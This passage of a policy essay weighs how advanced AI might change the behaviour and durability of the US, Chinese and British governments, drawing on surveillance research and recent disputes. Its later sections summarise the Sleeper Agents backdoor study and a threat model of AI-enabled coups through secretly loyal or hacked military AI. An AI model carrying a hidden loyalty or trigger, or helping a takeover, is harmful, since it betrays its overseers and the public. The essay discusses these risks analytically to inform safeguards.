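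The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists who heard this explanation in 1988 found it plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories.

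The American and Soviet governments had both promised to give up biological weapons, under a treaty with no inspections that could have caught either of them cheating. Scrutiny at home differed greatly. An American agency broke the rules on a tiny scale and Congress found out within six years, whereas the Soviet programme lasted two decades and continued after a fatal accident. This fits the evidence that limits on the executive improve conduct. But the two governments also valued the weapons differently, and nobody knows what Nixon would have done if his generals had thought them essential.

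### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 24 Hegseth gave it three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to label it a military supply-chain risk or use a defence production law to make it supply Claude without the limits. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

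On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its opinions, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his department wrote to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here."

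Hegseth had also labelled the company a risk under a different law, and in a separate case a court in Washington upheld that label on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that a department unhappy with the model could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing,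 because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Hegseth said that an unelected company was seeking a veto over military operations. That is a serious argument, because a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for laws that voters can change. But the department could have met that concern by choosing one of the many other suppliers Hegseth said it had, instead of trying to cripple a company that had asked for limits.

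Both courts ruled only on whether the government could punish a supplier for refusing to help it use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human approval. Neither decided whether those uses are legal. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can change it. The legal limits on both uses are therefore about as uncertain as they were before the lawsuits.

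Outside scrutiny worked better. The emails, the memo and the deadline are public because Anthropic sued and a judge examined the government's reasons. We know much less about the suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. As for restraint, the court record contains no evidence that the department used Claude for either purpose, but the department was unwilling to promise a supplier that it wouldn't.

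### A secret request about codebreaking

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, took a different approach later in the year. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research done by a small team working closely with it. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

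Slowing this research might be wise, since the same methods could expose banks and hospitals as well as foreign armies. But it is weak evidence of restraint, because the NSA would have stayed closely involved with any work that continued. The episode also shows no obvious legal limit or outside check. The administration and the companies talked privately for months, and the public learned of the request through leaks. If the companies had said nothing, the government might not have known what their models could do.

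### China's rules for companies and for itself

China has regulated AI services earlier and more tightly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to keep the chatbots' output in line with "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu opened its chatbot to everyone only after it got approval that month. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Complying takes Chinese companies time and money, so the government is clearly willing to slow its own industry. But the 2023 rules do not cover systems that an organisation uses without offering them to the public, which excludes most of what the police and the army do.

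Policing in Xinjiang is the best-documented example of how the Chinese state uses AI that it controls directly. A police platform there combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out suspects. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 suspicious people in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps that they called training centres. No court stopped this, and the public learned of it from leaks and foreign researchers. A Chinese company would also find it very hard to refuse as Anthropic did, because a 2017 law requires organisations to assist with state intelligence work.

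On safety, official statements are more reassuring. China signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley summit in 2023, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese government framework published in September 2025 discusses the danger of humans losing control of AI. These positions may be sincere, since a ruling party that fears any loss of control has good reason to fear losing control of AI. But Beijing has given up little for them so far, and the Soviet germ programme shows why a promise that outsiders can't check is weak evidence.

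### Britain

Britain has fewer powerful AI systems to misuse. Its leading developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. In 2023 the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Companies give it access voluntarily. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not published a bill.

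Police use of facial recognition shows how British limits work in practice. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and continued using the technology. British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, although there was still no law written specifically to govern the practice. A judge must approve the intelligence agencies' warrants to collect data in bulk, but in 2023 a tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had held some people's data unlawfully for years.

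British officials obey the courts, but the courts tend to intervene late and leave the technology in place. There is little evidence either way on whether the government would show restraint, because it has not yet had to give up an AI capability it badly wanted.

From these three records, we can roughly rank the governments on how they treat people at home, with China well behind the other two. The ranking reflects a few years of present conduct, with AI systems much weaker than those in the race argument, and the American record changed a great deal within one year.

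### Where the comparison with AI fails

A thief can copy an AI model without removing the original, which is impossible with a warhead. Pakistan has kept its nuclear weapons through repeated political upheaval, but the smuggling network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan copied three warhead designs and passed at least one to Libya. The theft of a model would also be harder to detect, because nothing would be missing. Even missing warheads can go unnoticed. In August 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear warheads across the country without its crew's knowledge, and nobody missed them for about 36 hours. South Africa's disarmament would be hard to repeat with AI models, because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of a deleted file.

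Nuclear weapons are also nearly useless for seizing power at home. The Algiers generals seem to have thought of the bomb late, and Sokov considers the launch console a marginal part of the August coup. Neither the generals nor the coup plotters could have used a nuclear explosion to win over Paris or Moscow. An AI system that can find opponents and run security forces would be much more useful to people planning a takeover, so they would probably go after it first. Officials also have many more chances to abuse AI because they use it every day, while a government can own a bomb for decades without using it.

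Private ownership may be the largest difference. Governments built nearly all nuclear weapons themselves, and the officers who guarded them worked for the state. Companies build the most powerful AI, so they can bargain with a government or, as Anthropic did, refuse to supply the technology. Their influence drops sharply once they deliver a model. According to the evidence in Lin's order, Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, change a model already running on military systems, or shut it down. Its two limits existed only in a contract. After delivery, the government is the custodian, and only its own institutions and staff can restrain it.

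## How advanced AI could change the durability of regimes

The historical survival rates, like the evidence on conduct, come from governments that needed many people's cooperation, and regimes have often fallen when enough of those people withdrew it. Governments also needed many people to watch the population. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany had one secret-police spy for every 66 citizens, and notes that most dictatorships could never build a secret police that large.

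AI can already do much of the work of surveillance, and more advanced systems could do the work of many officials and soldiers. Fewer people would then be in a position to refuse orders, which would make a dictatorship harder to overthrow. It might also make a democracy easier to overthrow, because an elected leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would need fewer accomplices. The historical failure rates could therefore be too high for China and too low for the United States. Most of the evidence so far is about surveillance.

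### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful study is *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police or other security agencies bought from one of the country's 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

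Local police bought more of this software after unrest. That makes its effect hard to measure, because a simple comparison would find the most software in the most restless places. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. They worked out which conditions tend to go with unrest, such as the presence or absence of thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Then they asked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in places whose police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is

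unrest = b1 × AI + b2 × weather + b3 × (weather × AI)

All three quantities are in standard deviations, a measure of how far a place is from the average. The model also allows for fixed differences between places and for changes over time that affect the whole country. The estimate for b2 was 0.92 and for b3 was −0.23. In a place with one standard deviation more AI than average, the effect of the weather on unrest was 0.69, a quarter less than the 0.92 in an average place. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the software made no difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities having both more software and fewer protests.

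The estimate is shaky. In the basic version it is significant only at the 10 percent level, though it reaches the usual 5 percent level once the model accounts for population. Weather alone barely predicts unrest, so the method depends on combining it with protests elsewhere on the same day. The outcome measured is local unrest, most of which never threatened the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, at least "(yet)".

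Two other findings may matter more for durability. Police forces that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs, so AI was already replacing some of the people a ruler depends on. Companies that won a police contract in an area with unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including software for ordinary businesses. Repression can therefore help pay for better AI, which makes repression easier.

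### Do dictators who use it last longer?

Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships worldwide and a wider set of digital tools, including censorship, online propaganda and internet shutdowns. Protest was less likely where governments relied more on these tools. Those governments also used more torture and imprisonment, so they were adding digital methods to the old ones. Dictatorships that relied more on digital tools lasted only slightly longer, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the data cover a short period in which few regimes would have ended anyway, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

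Even a modest ability to stop protests early could keep a regime in power. In Kuran's example of the ten-person town, one person's change of heart increased the number of protesters from one to nine. If the police had arrested that person first, there would still have been only one protester. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) uses game theory to study this kind of preventive repression, and predicts that autocrats will both use it more and get better at it. The difficulty for the police is knowing whom to arrest, and better AI would help them most with that.

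Language models can extend surveillance from matching faces to files to reading what a whole population writes. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had also used ChatGPT to draft promotional material, which described sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. Evidence from 2014 to 2020 may therefore understate what such governments can do now.

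*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* reports that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and that their institutions tend to get worse at the same time. The researchers wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that they think rulers who wanted more control sought both the AI and weaker institutions, and that they do not think the AI caused the decline. They found no such pattern in mature democracies, but found tentative evidence that weak democracies and autocracies that imported a lot of this AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later.

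In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) think AI helps governments that are becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local informants before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy AI that partly replaces one, and its successors may find the system hard to remove.

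### The limits of watching everyone

Carrozza and colleagues report that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has tightened. Most protesters want unpaid wages or compensation for land, and surveillance does not resolve those grievances. Still, there might have been far more protests without it, and a ruling party can survive many separate wage disputes if nobody organizes them into a larger movement.

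Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that mass prediction of disloyalty cannot work well because real threats are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them, as in forecasts of regime change. If ten people in a million are dangerous to the regime, a system that is 99 percent accurate flags about 10,000 innocent people. The police can raise the threshold for an alert, but then they miss some of the ten. If they instead arrest everyone flagged, they create new enemies. In 2022, officials in Henan province angered the public by reportedly turning people's Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about frozen bank deposits.

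Better AI could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can. The 10,000 false alarms come from an error rate of 1 percent, and at 0.001 percent there would be only about ten. Some governments will also tolerate a great many false alarms, as the mass detentions in Xinjiang showed. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about adaptation is stronger. People who know what the system looks for will use code words or leave their phones at home, and local officials will feed it whatever numbers please their superiors. A system trained on such data may never reach an error rate of 0.001 percent.

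In January 2026, Iran's AI cameras failed to stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The regime survived because armed men were willing to shoot, and they may have killed more than 30,000 people. If those men had refused, the government might well have fallen. The research on surveillance does not show what happens when a ruler no longer needs the cooperation of such men.

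### How a small group could take over a democracy

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed cooperation and have often failed for lack of it, as in Algiers in 1961 and Moscow in 1991, when officers held back or ignored their superiors. Machines built to obey one person would not withhold their cooperation in this way.

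They identify three dangers, each of which calls for different safeguards.

| Danger | How someone could use it | Safeguards they propose |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A president replaces the officials and soldiers who would refuse illegal orders | Build government AI to obey the law over any individual, and let no single person command enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalties | An insider at an AI company hides a loyalty in a model that the army later buys | Let independent experts inspect models, training data and code, and buy military AI from several suppliers |
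| Exclusive access | A few people use the best AI to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else has its equal | Share information and capabilities with several independent bodies |

Researchers have built something similar to a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a secret loyalty could also spread to later AI systems, because current ones increasingly help to build them.

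The takeover could happen in several ways. Conspirators could turn the armed forces' AI systems against the government, either by hacking them or by giving orders through a flawed chain of command. They could also build their own force with AI and robots, though this would take longer and be harder to hide. Or an elected leader could harass opponents and remove people who object from courts and agencies, as elected leaders have done before, but use loyal AI to do it faster and with fewer human helpers.

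The first two routes face serious practical objections. Armies still rely mostly on people, and replacing those people would take factories and years of purchases that others could notice. If several companies have AI of similar strength, defenders can use one company's system to detect or resist an attack by another's. Holding the capital would not by itself let conspirators govern a country whose states run their own police and elections. Conspirators who hand their coup to an AI system also have to trust it not to take power for itself.

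These objections are weaker against a takeover by an elected leader, who already commands the government and can proceed one step at a time. At first he would need only enough AI to keep agencies running after he fired the staff who objected, not robot soldiers. This kind of takeover also has the best historical precedent, and Svolik found no age at which democracies became safe from it. A forecaster adjusting the American failure rate for AI should start with this risk.

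### Could AI make rulers easier to restrain?

AI could also strengthen checks on those in power. An AI system designed to refuse illegal orders would refuse every time, while a frightened or ambitious officer might obey. It could also record each instruction for a court to read. A congressional committee with a few dozen staff could use AI to go through millions of pages of government documents, and a small opposition party could get legal and research help that it could not otherwise afford.

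All of this depends on who sets up the system and who can use it. If a president can change the instructions or delete the record, a machine that obeys orders is worse than an officer who is reluctant to follow them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want legislatures to have their own technical experts. In China, the party controls both the courts and the companies that offer AI to the public, so we have little reason to expect the party's opponents to benefit first.

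*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents can cross borders and break the law, and the secret police cannot frighten them into confessing. Automation would also leave these states with many unemployed and angry citizens. But democracies could lose control of such agents too. And unemployed workers cannot strike, so their anger may threaten the government less than it would have before.

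### Lock-in

If AI strengthens rulers, the effect could last far longer than any dictatorship so far. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Their argument starts with storage. Constitutions survive for centuries because people can copy them exactly, but people still disagree about what they mean. A digital record could include a detailed description of the founders' values, or even an AI system that could answer questions as they would have. Copies protect it against damage. Suppose any one copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error each year, and machines correct errors by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is

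3p² − 2p³, where p = 0.001

or about 3 in a million. With nine copies it is about 1 in 8 trillion, as long as the errors are independent.

Next, somebody has to carry out the institution's goals. Human rulers grow old, and their successors want other things, as when Deng came to power after Mao in China. An AI system need not age, and if its aims began to drift, others could detect this by comparing it with a saved original, then restore it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a ruler could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. It could keep copies of itself in many places, but it would also need to be stronger than any rival or have an unbreakable agreement with its rivals.

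This argument is about what is possible, and each step depends on technology that does not exist yet. Most importantly, it assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long-run future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Others expect lock-in to become an urgent question soon. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, will start within ten years.

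A forecast for 2056 only has to consider whether AI could make a regime nearly impossible to remove for two or three decades, which requires much less than making one last a million years. A government could become that secure at home without dominating the world, though it could still lose a war.

### A hazard that changes after five years

Suppose powerful AI arrives after five years and changes a regime's annual risk of ending from h1 to h2. The chance that the regime lasts thirty years is

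(1 − h1)^5 × (1 − h2)^25

The table starts from two annual breakdown rates close to historical ones, 0.5 percent for an old democracy and 3 percent for a party regime. In its three scenarios, AI cuts the rate to a tenth after year five, leaves it unchanged, or multiplies it by five. Nobody has measured these effects, so their sizes are illustrative.

| Regime | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 30 years if AI cuts the risk to a tenth | Lasts 30 years if nothing changes | Lasts 30 years if AI multiplies the risk by five |
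|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old democracy | 98% | 96% | 86% | 52% |
| Party regime | 86% | 80% | 40% | 1% |

Depending on which column applies, the party regime could be anywhere from almost certain to collapse within thirty years to very likely to survive. The first five years would look the same in every column, so a forecaster who watched the regime until AI arrived would learn almost nothing about which one applied.

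If AI entrenches both regimes, at least two-thirds of the risk over thirty years falls in the first five, so the important forecast is who will govern when AI becomes decisive. Predicting the regime at that date is easier than predicting it thirty years ahead, but predicting the leader is harder. At the end of 2031, the winner of the 2028 election will normally be president of the United States, and Xi may or may not still lead China. If the date slips to 2036, the forecast has to cover the 2032 election as well. Tetlock's experts struggled to predict changes of leader even over a few years, and if AI locks in a ruler's values as well as his regime, who the leader is could matter more than anything else.

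If AI destabilises regimes, historical breakdown rates are too low, and they are most misleading for the safest countries. If the three effects in the table are equally likely, the party regime's average chance of survival is 40 percent, the same as if AI changed nothing. The old democracy's chance falls from 86 percent to 78 percent, because it was already so likely to survive that AI could reduce its chance much more than increase it.

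AI could also make the democracy less durable and the party regime more durable. If it helps elected leaders to take over and helps dictators to stay, the democracy has a 52 percent chance of lasting thirty years and the party regime an 80 percent chance. The surveillance research gives some support to the idea that AI helps dictators stay. The case that it helps elected leaders take over rests so far only on the argument of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar and a long record of elected leaders who tried to take over without AI.

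### How racing could change the country that races

A government that races to build advanced AI may also weaken the institutions it hopes to protect. Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals believe the project will give the United States a decisive advantage, they have a reason to attack it before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. Even if no attack came, the threat would give a president grounds to claim emergency powers, keep the project secret and bring it under central control.

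The original Manhattan Project shows how far secrecy can go in a democracy. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks after he became president. Some of the arrangements outlasted the emergency, including the president's power to order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

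American institutions have also stopped emergency measures. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he returned them. But that seizure was public. From 1945 to 1975 the government secretly collected copies of international telegrams under a programme called Shamrock, and Congress did not expose it for thirty years. A secret AI project would be more like Shamrock than the steel seizure.

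Moving advanced AI development into a single national project would remove another kind of check. While several companies build advanced AI, one can refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic did, and others can supply Congress, the states or the opposition. Supporters could reply that one project is easier to guard against theft and to inspect than five competing companies, and that private executives might abuse their power too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that centralising could reduce some other risks, but they want governments to do it only if it is necessary to reduce those risks, and to build protections against a coup into any plan for it.

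The United States remained a democracy through the Second World War and the Cold War, which is evidence that a country can run an arms race and stay democratic. But nuclear weapons were almost useless for controlling Americans, whereas advanced AI could run a police force. The winner of an AI race would also have spent several years getting used to secrecy.

Even a fairly small effect on a democracy's durability would cancel the benefits of racing. In the worked example where country A was 2.6 times as likely as country B to behave well, A had an 80 percent chance of still being a democracy when it mattered. If racing lowered that chance to about 68 percent, the gain from racing would be gone. Over thirty years, that drop corresponds to a rise in the annual risk of breakdown from 0.7 percent to 1.3 percent. Letting congressional inspectors into the project might keep the risk nearer 0.7 percent,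 but it would slow the project somewhat and make leaks to the rival more likely.
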